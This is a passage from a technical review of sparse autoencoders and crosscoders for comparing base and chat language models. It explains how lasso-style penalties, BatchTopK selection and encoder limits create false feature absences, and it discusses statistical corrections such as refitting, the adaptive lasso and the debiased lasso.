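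Trained dictionaries have much higher coherence than the best case. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the Welch bound on maximum coherence is about 0.015. Chaudhry and colleagues measured a maximum coherence of 1.000 (to three decimals) in their TopK SAEs, and between 0.585 and 0.989 in SAEs trained with their own modified L1 penalty. Even at 0.585, the guarantee covers only one active latent.

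### Does a large dictionary have to fail?

Chaudhry and colleagues make the stronger claim that the irrepresentable condition is "necessarily violated" in overcomplete dictionaries (those with more directions than dimensions). They say this is because language-model features are naturally very similar to one another.

In one sense they are right. When directions outnumber dimensions, some direction must be an exact combination of others, $d_j = \sum_i a_i d_i$. If the latents on the right are active with signs that match the $a_i$, the total for $d_j$ is $\sum_i |a_i|$. This is at least 1, because otherwise the combination would be too short to have length one. So some pattern of active latents always breaks the condition. (Latent activations can't be negative, which limits the choice of signs, but such a pattern still exists whenever there are more than twice as many latents as dimensions.)

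However, the pattern might need thousands of active latents and might never occur on a real token. With only one latent active, the condition holds in a dictionary of any size, provided it has no duplicates. The coherence calculation doesn't prove failure either, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that all the overlaps are as large as the largest one and that they all add up in the worst possible way.

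The average case, modelled with random directions, is much milder. If the crosscoder's 73,728 directions were random and 100 latents were active, the total for an inactive latent would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so reaching 1 would take nearly seven standard deviations. Even with more than 73,000 inactive latents to check, the condition would fail on fewer than one token in a million. Recovery with random directions is also very likely once the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times $k\log(N/k)$, a standard result in compressed sensing that O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) use in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Without the constant, this threshold is about 660 here, compared with the 4,608 dimensions available.

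The dictionary's size alone therefore doesn't justify "necessarily". But real directions aren't random, and the near-duplicates that Chaudhry and colleagues measured could make the condition fail on any token where one of them is active. Whether a particular zero can be trusted depends on which other latents are active and how similar their directions are.

All of this concerns zeros in the latent activations. When a crosscoder's decoder direction for the base model is zero, the relevant regression instead has the latents' activations over the training tokens as its predictors. There are far more tokens than latents, so the Welch bound sets no minimum on the predictors' coherence. The risk in this regression comes from latents that tend to fire together.

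### Losing concepts without an L1 penalty

False zeros can occur even without an L1 penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed SAEs without the penalty and found that they could still shrink concepts or lose them. Their SAE has no bias terms and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Each latent's activation is the dot product of its direction with the model's activation, or zero if that product is negative (ReLU).

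In their example, three concepts share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of the directions have an overlap of $-1/2$. The true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder computes

$$0.7 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.3, \qquad 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 + 0.3) = 0, \qquad 0.3 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 + 0.5) = -0.3 .$$

After ReLU, the SAE reports (0.3, 0, 0). The strongest concept has lost more than half its strength, and the other two have vanished.

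The two concepts vanish for different reasons. Three equal directions at 120 degrees sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength doesn't change the activation. Strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) therefore produce the same vector, and no method could tell from that vector that the weakest concept was present. But the concept with strength 0.5 is recoverable. A nonnegative lasso with $\lambda = 0.05$ gives (0.3, 0.1, 0) on the same three directions. The encoder misses this concept because it computes each direction's overlap with the activation separately, without correcting for the other directions. TopK with $k = 2$ would select the right two latents but still give this one a strength of zero.

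Cui and colleagues argue that the SAE in the example is optimal. They state that using the concept directions as the SAE's weights minimizes the reconstruction loss when those directions form a polygon like this one. This can't hold in general if the SAE has extra latents. Four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but at least two of the three concepts then have no matching latent. This is arguably worse for claims of absence, since concepts are missing even though the reconstruction is perfect.

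They also prove that recovery works under extreme sparsity. If each concept is almost always inactive, and no two concept directions have a positive overlap, then the SAE with the concept directions as its weights is optimal and recovers the concepts. With exactly as many latents as concepts, it is the only optimum, apart from the order of the latents. This holds because a token then contains at most one concept, so nothing interferes with it, and every other latent's overlap with that concept is zero or less.

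A real crosscoder is far from meeting either assumption. A token with 100 active latents isn't extremely sparse in this sense. An $m$-dimensional space can hold at most $2m$ directions with no positive overlap between any two. For the stacked Gemma activations, that limit is 9,216, an eighth of the number of latents in the crosscoder.

### What a one-pass encoder can't compute

O'Neill and colleagues prove that the weakness in this example is general. They assume that at least two concepts can be active at once, that there are more concepts than dimensions, and that the directions are spread out well enough for an ideal method to recover every sparse combination. Under these conditions, an encoder that applies one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU can't recover them all. The amortisation gap is how far such an encoder falls short of the best possible sparse code.

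The three directions at 120 degrees show why. If at most two concepts are active, the first concept is present on every activation in the 240-degree sector that runs from the second direction through the first to the third. A ReLU latent without a bias is on exactly where a linear function is positive, which is a half-plane, or 180 degrees. It must therefore be off for at least a quarter of the directions on which the concept is present. A bias can shift the edge of the half-plane, but the edge stays straight, so the latent still can't match the sector.

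The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and it applies to encoders that must handle every sparse combination, including combinations that never occur in text. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that a more expressive encoder closes the gap only if it is trained well enough. One can test a suspicious zero by keeping the learned decoder and solving the sparse coding problem for that token, which O'Neill and colleagues call inference-time optimisation. If the latent is active in that solution, the encoder caused the zero.

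Chaudhry and colleagues give another reason to distrust the encoder, based on stability. With a fixed set $A$ of active latents, the lasso solution is

$$\hat{f}_A = (D_A^\top D_A)^{-1}(D_A^\top x - \lambda \mathbf{1}),$$

where $D_A$ holds the active directions and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A small change in $x$ can change the solution by up to $1/\sigma_{\min}$ times as much, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $D_A$. For two directions with overlap $r$, this factor is $1/\sqrt{1-r}$. It is 1.4 when $r = 0.5$, 10 when $r = 0.99$, and 100 when $r = 0.9999$. That is why noise can decide which of two near-duplicates the lasso keeps.

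A shallow encoder can respond that steeply only if its weights are very large, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps them moderate. In their account, training then pushes the values of the unstable latents below zero. ReLU passes no gradient there, so those latents never recover. An auditor would then find no working latent for a concept because it resembles other concepts.

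The sensitivity calculation is ordinary linear algebra and hard to dispute, but the account of what training does next is less certain. As long as the L1 solution is unique, it changes continuously with the input, however steeply, although Chaudhry and colleagues describe it as discontinuous. Dead latents also occur without an L1 penalty. In their Llama experiments, between 80 and 88 percent of TopK latents never fired, compared with 39 to 55 percent under their modified L1 penalty. They trained the TopK SAEs without the auxiliary losses that usually revive dead latents, which probably increased the TopK figures. They also suggest that some latents stayed off because about 400 million training tokens were too few for very rare concepts.

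### When the true dictionary is the only answer

A dictionary is identifiable if the data could not have come from a different one, apart from trivial changes such as reordering its entries. The usual condition involves the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is above $2k$, two different codes with at most $k$ active concepts each cannot produce the same activation, because subtracting one from the other would give a dependence among at most $2k$ directions.

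For 100 active concepts, the spark must exceed 200. It can be as high as 4,609 in 4,608 dimensions, but a single pair of duplicates reduces it to 2. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so we cannot simply check it for a large dictionary.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederive a classical result from this condition. The true dictionary is identifiable, up to the order and scale of its entries, if activations are noiseless linear combinations of at most $k$ concepts, the spark exceeds $2k$, and every combination of up to $k$ concepts is possible. "Dog" and "labrador" violate the last assumption, because "labrador" can't occur without "dog". Squires and Ravikumar add that the class of models that ordinary SAEs fit lacks this guarantee, because it doesn't constrain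 the spark.

Training can also reach zero reconstruction loss with the wrong dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs and crosscoders together, in the regime where a token rarely contains more than one concept. Zero loss then only requires the network to map each concept's direction back to itself. When there are more latents than concepts, many dictionaries do this, and some contain none of the true concepts. The loss in this analysis has no L1 term, and adding one might rule out some of these solutions. Still, low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary has the right entries.

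Two other results give guarantees for narrower situations. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a result about the network rather than the SAE. A classifier's activations retain enough information to recover every sparse concept if the labels depend on the concepts through a matrix with spark above $2k$, the representation has enough dimensions, and training has reached the global optimum. Recovery then means finding the unique sparsest solution, which a one-pass encoder isn't guaranteed to do. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers all the concepts when the data follow the paper's statistical model. The algorithm controls sparsity by adjusting each latent's bias during training, so the proof doesn't cover L1 or TopK training.

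Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, seek a more modest guarantee, that two training runs on the same data will agree. They first show that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They then prove that two runs must nearly agree on both directions and activations if several conditions hold. Reconstruction error must be low on almost every input. For any two inputs, the latents active on either one must all have directions nearly perpendicular to each other. Latents must also occur in varied enough combinations and strengths. The result doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is correct, since two runs could agree on the same wrong one.

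Agreement is useful because researchers can measure it on real models. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 40 active latents per token and different random seeds. After they matched the latents of two runs, the active sets shared about 40 percent of their union, so roughly 17 of the 40 latents active in one run corresponded to latents that the other run had set to zero. The overlap fell to 35 percent when they replaced the encoder with a step-by-step sparse solver.

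## How L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders decide that a feature belongs to one model

An L1 crosscoder is close to being two sparse autoencoders that have to switch their latents on and off together. With a half in front of each squared error, as before, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)\right].$$

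Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave out the halves, so their version would have $\lambda/2$ where the results below have $\lambda$. (Minder and colleagues print the two errors without squares. The results below are for squared errors.)

An SAE can keep all its decoder directions at length one, but a crosscoder can't, because researchers compare the lengths between models. The penalty therefore has to include the lengths. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. With the lengths included, the penalty depends only on the contribution $f_j d_j$ that each latent makes to each model's reconstruction.

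When the loss is written in terms of contributions, it splits into a base part and a chat part, each with its own squared error and penalty. Only the shared activations $f_j$ connect them. The loss has no term that rewards using one latent for both models, and this is the underlying cause of both Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

### One group of coefficients per model

Statisticians call this kind of penalty the group lasso, which *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) credits to Yuan and Lin. It suits variables that belong together, such as the yes/no variables that encode one multiple-choice answer. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) writes the penalty as $\lambda \sum_g \theta_g \|\beta_g\|$, where $\beta_g$ holds the coefficients in group $g$ and $\theta_g$ is the group's weight. The coefficients in a group are either all zero or all nonzero.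 If every group has one member and the weights are equal, the group lasso is the ordinary lasso.

When a crosscoder's latent activations are held fixed, the entries of its decoder directions can be treated as the coefficients, with one group per latent for each model. For Gemma 2 2B, each latent has 2,304 entries for the base model and 2,304 for the chat model. The weight $\theta_g$ is the latent's total activation over the training tokens. Because the groups are separate, training can set the whole base direction to zero without changing the chat direction.

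A crosscoder could instead penalise the joint length $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, which puts all 4,608 entries in one group. *Group Variable Selection via a Hierarchical Lasso and Its Oracle Property* (2010) explains why such a penalty selects the variables in a group "all-in-all-out". The squares under the root behave like a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients but doesn't set individual ones to zero, so if any entry in the group is nonzero, they all are.

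Minder and colleagues compare the slopes of the two penalties. Suppose the base direction has length $b$ and the chat direction has length $a$. Shortening the base direction by a small amount reduces the sum of lengths, $a + b$, by the same amount, however short the base direction already is. The joint length, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, falls by only $b/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ times as much. This fraction goes to zero with $b$, so the pressure to shrink the base direction fades before its length reaches zero.

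Lindsey and colleagues write that the joint version of the penalty gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0, and that it may be preferable when finding model-specific features isn't important, but they used the sum in all their experiments. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint version produces no exclusive features. The sharply separate group of exclusive latents therefore results from the choice of penalty, and Minder and colleagues conclude that the three clean clusters are an artifact of the loss. The existence of a cluster at zero in an L1 crosscoder is thus no evidence that the base model lacks the concepts in it, although a concept the model really lacks would get a zero too.

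### Complete Shrinkage

When exactly does a base direction become zero? Hold everything else fixed, and let $r_i$ be the part of the base model's activation on token $i$ that the other latents leave unexplained. As a function of the base direction $d$, the loss summed over tokens is

$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_i - f_i d\|^2 + \lambda \|d\| \sum_i f_i .$$

Moving $d$ slightly away from zero reduces the first term by at most $\|\sum_i f_i r_i\|$ per unit of length and adds $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ per unit to the second. The direction therefore stays at zero if

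$$\frac{\left\|\sum_i f_i r_i\right\|}{\sum_i f_i} \le \lambda .$$

The left-hand side is the length of the average unexplained part, where each token is weighted by how active the latent is on it. The lasso sets a coefficient to zero under the same condition, except that it uses a single overlap instead of the length of a vector.

Now take a concept that is either on or off. When it is on, it contributes a vector of length $c^{\text{base}}$ to the base model's activation and one of length $c^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model's. Suppose one latent is active on exactly those tokens and everything else averages out. The L1 crosscoder then reports contributions of length

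$$\max(c^{\text{base}} - \lambda,\; 0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(c^{\text{chat}} - \lambda,\; 0),$$

which is soft thresholding applied to each length. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same result for a single model's SAE. A crosscoder adds the possibility that one model's copy of the concept survives while the other's doesn't.

Suppose the true contributions are 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda = 0.5$. A penalty on the joint length shortens the combined vector by 0.5, from $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 1.55$ to about 1.05, which multiplies both contributions by about 0.68.

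| Method | Chat contribution | Base contribution | Relative norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit without a penalty (the true values) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Penalty on the joint length | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| L1 crosscoder | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Restoring the base contribution in full would reduce the squared-error term by 0.08 but raise the penalty by 0.2, so the L1 crosscoder leaves it out. The joint penalty also shrinks the estimates, but in proportion, so the relative norm difference is still correct. By contrast, subtracting the same amount from both lengths makes the two models look more different than they are.

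How bad can this get? If the chat contribution is above $\lambda$, a latent scores at least 0.9, the cut-off for chat-only, whenever

$$c^{\text{base}} \le 0.2\, c^{\text{chat}} + 0.8\, \lambda .$$

When the chat contribution is 1.5, the L1 crosscoder classifies a latent as chat-only for any base contribution up to 0.7, nearly half the chat contribution. The error is much larger for weak concepts. If the chat and base contributions are 0.6 and 0.5, the true score is 0.58, just inside the range for shared latents, but the L1 crosscoder shrinks the contributions to 0.1 and 0, which gives a score of 1.

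A ratio like 0.6 to 0.5 can arise even when both models use the concept in the same way. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model. If they were uniformly 20 percent larger, every concept equally important to both models would have contributions in this ratio, and the weakest concepts would lose their base directions first. Scaling the two models' activations to the same average length before training should prevent this case.

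The condition for a zero base direction uses an average over tokens, so a concept that is merely rare in the base model can also meet it. Suppose a concept contributes 2 in the chat model on every token where its latent is active, but contributes 2 in the base model on only a fifth of those tokens. The average base contribution is 0.4, which is below $\lambda$. If no other latent covers the concept, the crosscoder sets the latent's base direction to zero, even though the two models represent the concept identically whenever they both use it.

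### Latent Decoupling

Under Complete Shrinkage, the missing contribution ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. Under Latent Decoupling, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept, but other latents supply it. (Latent Scaling, a check that refits each latent without a penalty, uses this difference to tell the errors apart.)

Minder and colleagues give the argument in an appendix. In its simplest form, both models have a concept and use it on the same tokens. A crosscoder could represent it with one shared latent that has activation $\alpha$ and directions $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. It could also use twins: one latent with direction $d^{\text{base}}$ for the base model and zero for the chat model, and another with zero for the base model and $d^{\text{chat}}$ for the chat model, both with activation $\alpha$. The reconstructions are identical, and so are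 the penalties:

$$\lambda\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \lambda\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + 0\right) + \lambda\alpha\left(0 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

With a shared latent, one latent is active on a token. With twin latents, one for each model, two are active. L1 training penalizes total size rather than the number of active latents, so the loss is the same. But a researcher who looks at the decoder directions would see a shared concept in the first case and a chat-only concept in the second.

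In this simple case, the limited size of the dictionary favours the shared latent, since twins use up two entries. The more realistic case is less comforting. Suppose both models represent the concept by the same direction, but on overlapping sets of tokens: some tokens where both use it, some where only the chat model does, and some where only the base model does. Ideally, the dictionary would have a latent for each set. It can get the same loss with just two, a chat-only latent that covers every token where the chat model uses the concept and a base-only latent that does the same for the base model. If $s$ is the length of the concept's contribution, the costs are:

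| Which model uses the concept on the token | Three latents: number active | Three latents: penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | $2\lambda s$ | 2 | $2\lambda s$ |
| Chat only | 1 | $\lambda s$ | 1 | $\lambda s$ |
| Base only | 1 | $\lambda s$ | 1 | $\lambda s$ |

Now the limited dictionary size favours the wrong answer, because the two-latent version has the same loss and frees an entry for another concept.

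The tie is the duplicate-variable problem from regression. If we again treat the latents' activations over many tokens as the variables, twin latents with identical activations are duplicate columns, and the loss depends only on the sum of their base directions. If the concept's direction has length one in both models, the first latent could carry all, half or none of the base direction, with the second carrying the rest. The loss would be the same in each case, but the first latent's score would be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. So when a latent has such a twin, a base direction of zero is no evidence about the base model.

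Minder and colleagues looked for twins in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B by comparing the chat directions of chat-only latents with the base directions of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, then measured how often both latents in a pair were strongly active on the same inputs. About 60 percent of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, and a few of these almost never fired together. Other pairs overlapped substantially, as the derivation predicts. For the pairs that never overlap, a separate latent for each model is the right way to reconstruct the activations. Calling such a concept "chat-only" would still be a false absence, because the base model represents it with nearly the same direction but uses it in different contexts.

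### How BatchTopK changes the calculation

For each batch of $n$ tokens, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the $nk$ latent activations with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A latent's score on a token is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Apart from an auxiliary term that revives dead latents, the loss contains only the reconstruction errors for the two models.

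The score is the same quantity that the L1 loss penalises, but here it only determines which latents stay on. Once a latent is on, the loss doesn't penalise a longer base direction. Training fits the direction by ordinary least squares, so in the worked example its length would reach 1.5 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, provided the latent stays on wherever the concept is present. If the latent's score is too low on a token, BatchTopK turns it off for both models. BatchTopK can therefore miss a concept altogether, but it has no mechanism for removing a weak base contribution while keeping the chat one.

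BatchTopK also breaks the tie between a shared latent and its twins. Twins use two of the $nk$ places on every token where the shared latent would use one, and the extra place could be used to reduce the error somewhere else. The batch cut-off is a second reason why twins shouldn't last. In the worked example, the shared latent's score is 1.9, while the chat twin's is 1.5 and the base twin's is 0.4. If the cut-off is 1, the base twin is off. The base model's reconstruction error then contains the concept on exactly the tokens where the chat twin is active, so gradient descent lengthens the chat twin's base direction until it becomes a shared latent.

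Minder and colleagues note that when the models use a concept on overlapping sets of tokens, BatchTopK favors the correct solution only if the dictionary has room for an extra latent, because that solution needs three latents and the decoupled one needs two. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no chat-only latent whose direction closely matched that of a latent scoring below 0.6. But it had only 134 chat-only latents, compared with 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder. At the L1 crosscoder's rate, 134 latents would have produced four or five such pairs, so finding none is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence.

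The same reasoning applies to any method that directly limits the number of active latents, and Dumas and colleagues expect such methods to work about as well as BatchTopK. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which describes a dictionary trained on several models at once, gives a separate, practical reason to choose BatchTopK over L1: the number of features is more stable when the models' activations differ in scale.

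One kind of false absence remains after the change. It affects the concept that the base model represents at full strength but on only a fifth of the latent's tokens. Without a penalty, the latent's base direction has length 0.4 and its chat direction has length 2. The ratio of one fifth gives a score of exactly 0.9, so the latent still counts as chat-only. A dictionary with a second latent for the tokens where both models use the concept would avoid this mistake.

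### Without exact zeros, the cut-off decides

An L1 crosscoder can set a feature's decoder norm for one model to zero, though the feature may not be absent from that model. A BatchTopK crosscoder hardly ever produces a zero norm, even for a concept that the base model completely lacks.

Least squares fits noise, so a latent can get a nonzero base direction even when the base model doesn't use it. Suppose the latent is equally active on $n$ tokens, and the unexplained parts of the base model's activations on those tokens are unrelated to it, each with length $R$ and a random direction. The best-fitting base contribution is their average, which has length about $R/\sqrt{n}$. If $R$ is ten times the chat contribution and $n$ is 10,000, the base direction is a tenth as long as the chat direction, which gives a score of 0.95. An L1 penalty would have removed this false contribution, but it also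 removes true ones of the same size.

Initialization also matters. Minder and colleagues give each latent the same initial weights for both models, so every latent starts out perfectly shared. Training then has to shrink the base-model direction of a truly exclusive latent, and it can do so only on tokens where the latent is active. A latent that BatchTopK rarely selects may therefore stay close to its initial weights.

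Researchers have to choose how short a direction must be to count as absent. Some rank the latents and take a fixed number from the top. Minder and colleagues compared their L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder, most of which scored below 0.9. Jiralerspong and Bricken also took a fixed number, and the latents they selected for Qwen still had, on average, a Llama direction about a fifth as long as the Qwen direction.

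Others fix a threshold, and the thresholds vary widely. *ChronoLens* (2026), which applies crosscoders to language change, counts a feature as specific to one condition if its longest direction is at least four times as long as the next longest. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small ordinary ("dense") model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. They used BatchTopK, saw no clear division into three clusters, and set their thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7. The last column of the table applies each rule to the true contributions of 1.5 and 0.4, whose ratio is 0.27.

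| Source | Rule for an exclusive latent | Longest the shorter direction can be (longer one = 1) | Is the worked example exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Share of summed lengths above 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| Minder and colleagues | Relative norm difference of at least 0.9 | 0.20 | No |
| *ChronoLens* | Longest at least four times the next | 0.25 | No |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Relative norm difference above 0.7 | 0.60 | Yes |

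The loosest rule can classify a concept as absent from a model even when its direction there is more than half as long as in the other model. Chaudhari and colleagues count 3,226 latents as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. Those totals depend heavily on where the cut-off is set, and their distribution had no natural place for one.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits the thresholds separately for each training run. This adapts to differences in scale, but two latents with the same pair of lengths can get different labels in different runs. *ChronoLens* adds a more useful safeguard. It accepts that a crosscoder has separated the conditions only if the crosscoder finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as a null comparison does. This test guards against mistaking noise for a difference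 between models, but it can't show which individual latents are truly exclusive.

### The preference for shared latents

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with two latents that compete for one place. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it beats an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model.

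Some preference for shared latents might be reasonable, since helping to reconstruct both models is worth more than helping equally with one. But BatchTopK ranks latents by the sum of their lengths in the two models, not by how much they reduce the loss, which favors shared latents further. Suppose one latent contributes a vector of length 0.6 to each model, another contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model alone, and nothing else overlaps with them. Their scores are 1.2 and 1.0, so the shared latent ranks higher, even though it would reduce the squared-error term by only $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6^2 + 0.6^2) = 0.36$, compared with 0.5 for the exclusive latent. Scoring by joint length, the square root of the summed squared lengths, would rank them correctly, at 0.85 and 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried this variant and found that it did not produce more latents that passed their checks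 for being specific to the chat model.

L1 crosscoders share part of this bias. In the on/off case, a latent with a contribution of length $c$ reduces the L1 loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(c - \lambda)^2$ in each model it contributes to, on every token where it is active. A shared latent with equal contributions therefore reduces the loss twice as much as an exclusive one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that, because of this doubling, exclusive latents have to fire more often to get an entry when the dictionary is too small for every concept, and so end up mixing several concepts. In Anthropic's models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. L1 latents compete only for dictionary entries, though, while BatchTopK latents also compete to be among the activations kept in each batch of tokens.

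A preference for shared latents makes false absences in the base model less likely, but it can hide what finetuning added. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes this problem in models finetuned on one narrow behaviour. The change is rare and barely affects reconstruction, so shared latents keep filling the available places, and training seldom selects a latent for the new behaviour. The crosscoder may then have no chat-only latent for a concept that only the chat model has.

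A "shared" label can also mislead. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder on their two models, which had learned independently, and it labelled many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular. A latent with similar lengths in both models contributes about equally to each, but it may not contribute the same concept.

To address this, Minder and colleagues tested a version that selects latents separately for each model. It ranks them by $f_j \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|$ for the base model and by $f_j \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|$ for the chat model, with $k$ places in each ranking. In the chat model's ranking, the exclusive latent from the example now outranks its competitor, 1.0 to 0.6. As expected, this version produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents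 did not rise.

A likely reason is that, with separate rankings, a shared latent takes one place in the base model's allowance and one in the chat model's, and so does a pair of twins. This restores the tie that ordinary BatchTopK breaks in favor of the shared latent. The rule that stops ordinary BatchTopK from splitting shared concepts in two also makes it overlook concepts exclusive to one model.

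Other remedies keep the joint selection but reserve latents for differences between the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and places a separate, smaller limit on how many of the remaining latents can be selected. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder goes further by assigning each latent to the first model, the second model or both before training. A latent assigned to one model has a direction of exactly zero in the other. The design imposes this zero, so it is not a measurement of the other model, and a concept that both models have can still end up in a latent reserved for one.

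## Correcting for shrinkage and putting a bound on absence

Statisticians have several corrections for the lasso's shrinkage, and some of them have counterparts for SAEs and crosscoders. Most correct only the coefficients that the lasso leaves nonzero. To claim that a feature is absent, we need a bound on how large its true coefficient could be when the lasso has set it to zero.

### Refitting without the penalty

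The simplest correction uses the lasso only to choose the variables, then estimates their coefficients in a second regression with a weaker penalty or none. *Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond* (Takada and Fujisawa, 2023) describes several methods of this kind called relaxed lasso.

With uncorrelated variables and $\lambda = 1$, the lasso turns an estimate of 10 into 9 and an estimate of 0.8 into 0. Refitting restores the 10, but the 0 stays 0 because the second regression doesn't include that variable.

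Refitting can even reinforce a false zero. In Zhao and Yu's three-variable example, the outcome depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ with coefficients 2 and 3, and $x_3$ is a blend of the two with no effect of its own. At a penalty of 1, the lasso estimates the three coefficients as 0, 0.8 and 1.8. Refitting $x_2$ and $x_3$ without a penalty gives 1.4 and 2.4. The fit improves, but $x_1$ is still missing and the coefficient on the irrelevant $x_3$ has grown.

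At a penalty of 0.5, the lasso keeps all three variables, and the refit gives exactly 2, 3 and 0. Refitting therefore works best after a lasso that has kept too much. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, prove a result along these lines. Their method runs the lasso, refits the selected variables by ordinary least squares, and keeps the $q$ largest coefficients, where $q$ is the number of relevant variables. (The researcher has to supply $q$.)

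They show that this can find the right variables when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the earlier example, where one irrelevant variable is equally correlated with four uncorrelated relevant ones, refitting raises the correlation at which the method fails from a quarter to nearly a half, the largest value possible. (With $q$ relevant variables, it rises from $1/q$ to nearly $1/\sqrt{q}$.) The true coefficients still have to be large enough.

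BatchTopK training already resembles a refit and has the same weakness. A latent that it doesn't select on a token contributes nothing there.

### Penalizing small estimates more

The adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou introduced in 2006, starts from a first estimate $\tilde\beta$ and gives each variable its own penalty:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{|\tilde\beta_j|^{\gamma}} , \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

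A variable with a large first estimate pays almost nothing, and one with a small first estimate pays a lot. With uncorrelated variables, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the results are:

| First estimate | Lasso | Adaptive lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Takada and Fujisawa explain that when the plain lasso's penalty is large enough to select the right variables reliably, its estimates converge more slowly than those of ordinary regression. In theory, the adaptive lasso can select the right variables and still converge as fast as ordinary regression. Statisticians call this the oracle property, because the method performs as well as if an oracle had revealed the relevant variables in advance. The result requires a good first estimate, and Javanmard and Montanari note that the guarantee for Zou's method covers only the case where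 the number of variables stays fixed as the amount of data grows.

Whether the adaptive lasso avoids a false zero can depend on the first estimate. In the earlier example, two variables have correlation $-0.8$ and true coefficients 10 and 4, and the lasso with $\lambda = 1$ drops the second variable. If the first estimate comes from ordinary regression, the penalties on the two variables are 0.1 and 0.25, and the adaptive lasso keeps both. If it comes from the lasso, the first estimate for the second variable is zero and its penalty is infinite, so the adaptive lasso cannot recover it. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more variables than observations, so researchers then have to start from a penalized estimate.

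### The debiased lasso

A zero from the lasso still leaves information in the residual. In the two-variable example, the dropped variable has an overlap of 0.64 with the residual, and the kept one has an overlap of 1. The debiased lasso uses these overlaps to correct both estimates. With every variable scaled to length one, the formula is

$$\hat b = \hat\beta + M X^\top (y - X\hat\beta) ,$$

where $M$ is an approximate inverse of $X^\top X$. With two variables the exact inverse exists, and the correction comes to 4.2 for the first variable and 4 for the second. Adding these to the lasso estimates of 5.8 and 0 gives 10 and 4, the true coefficients.

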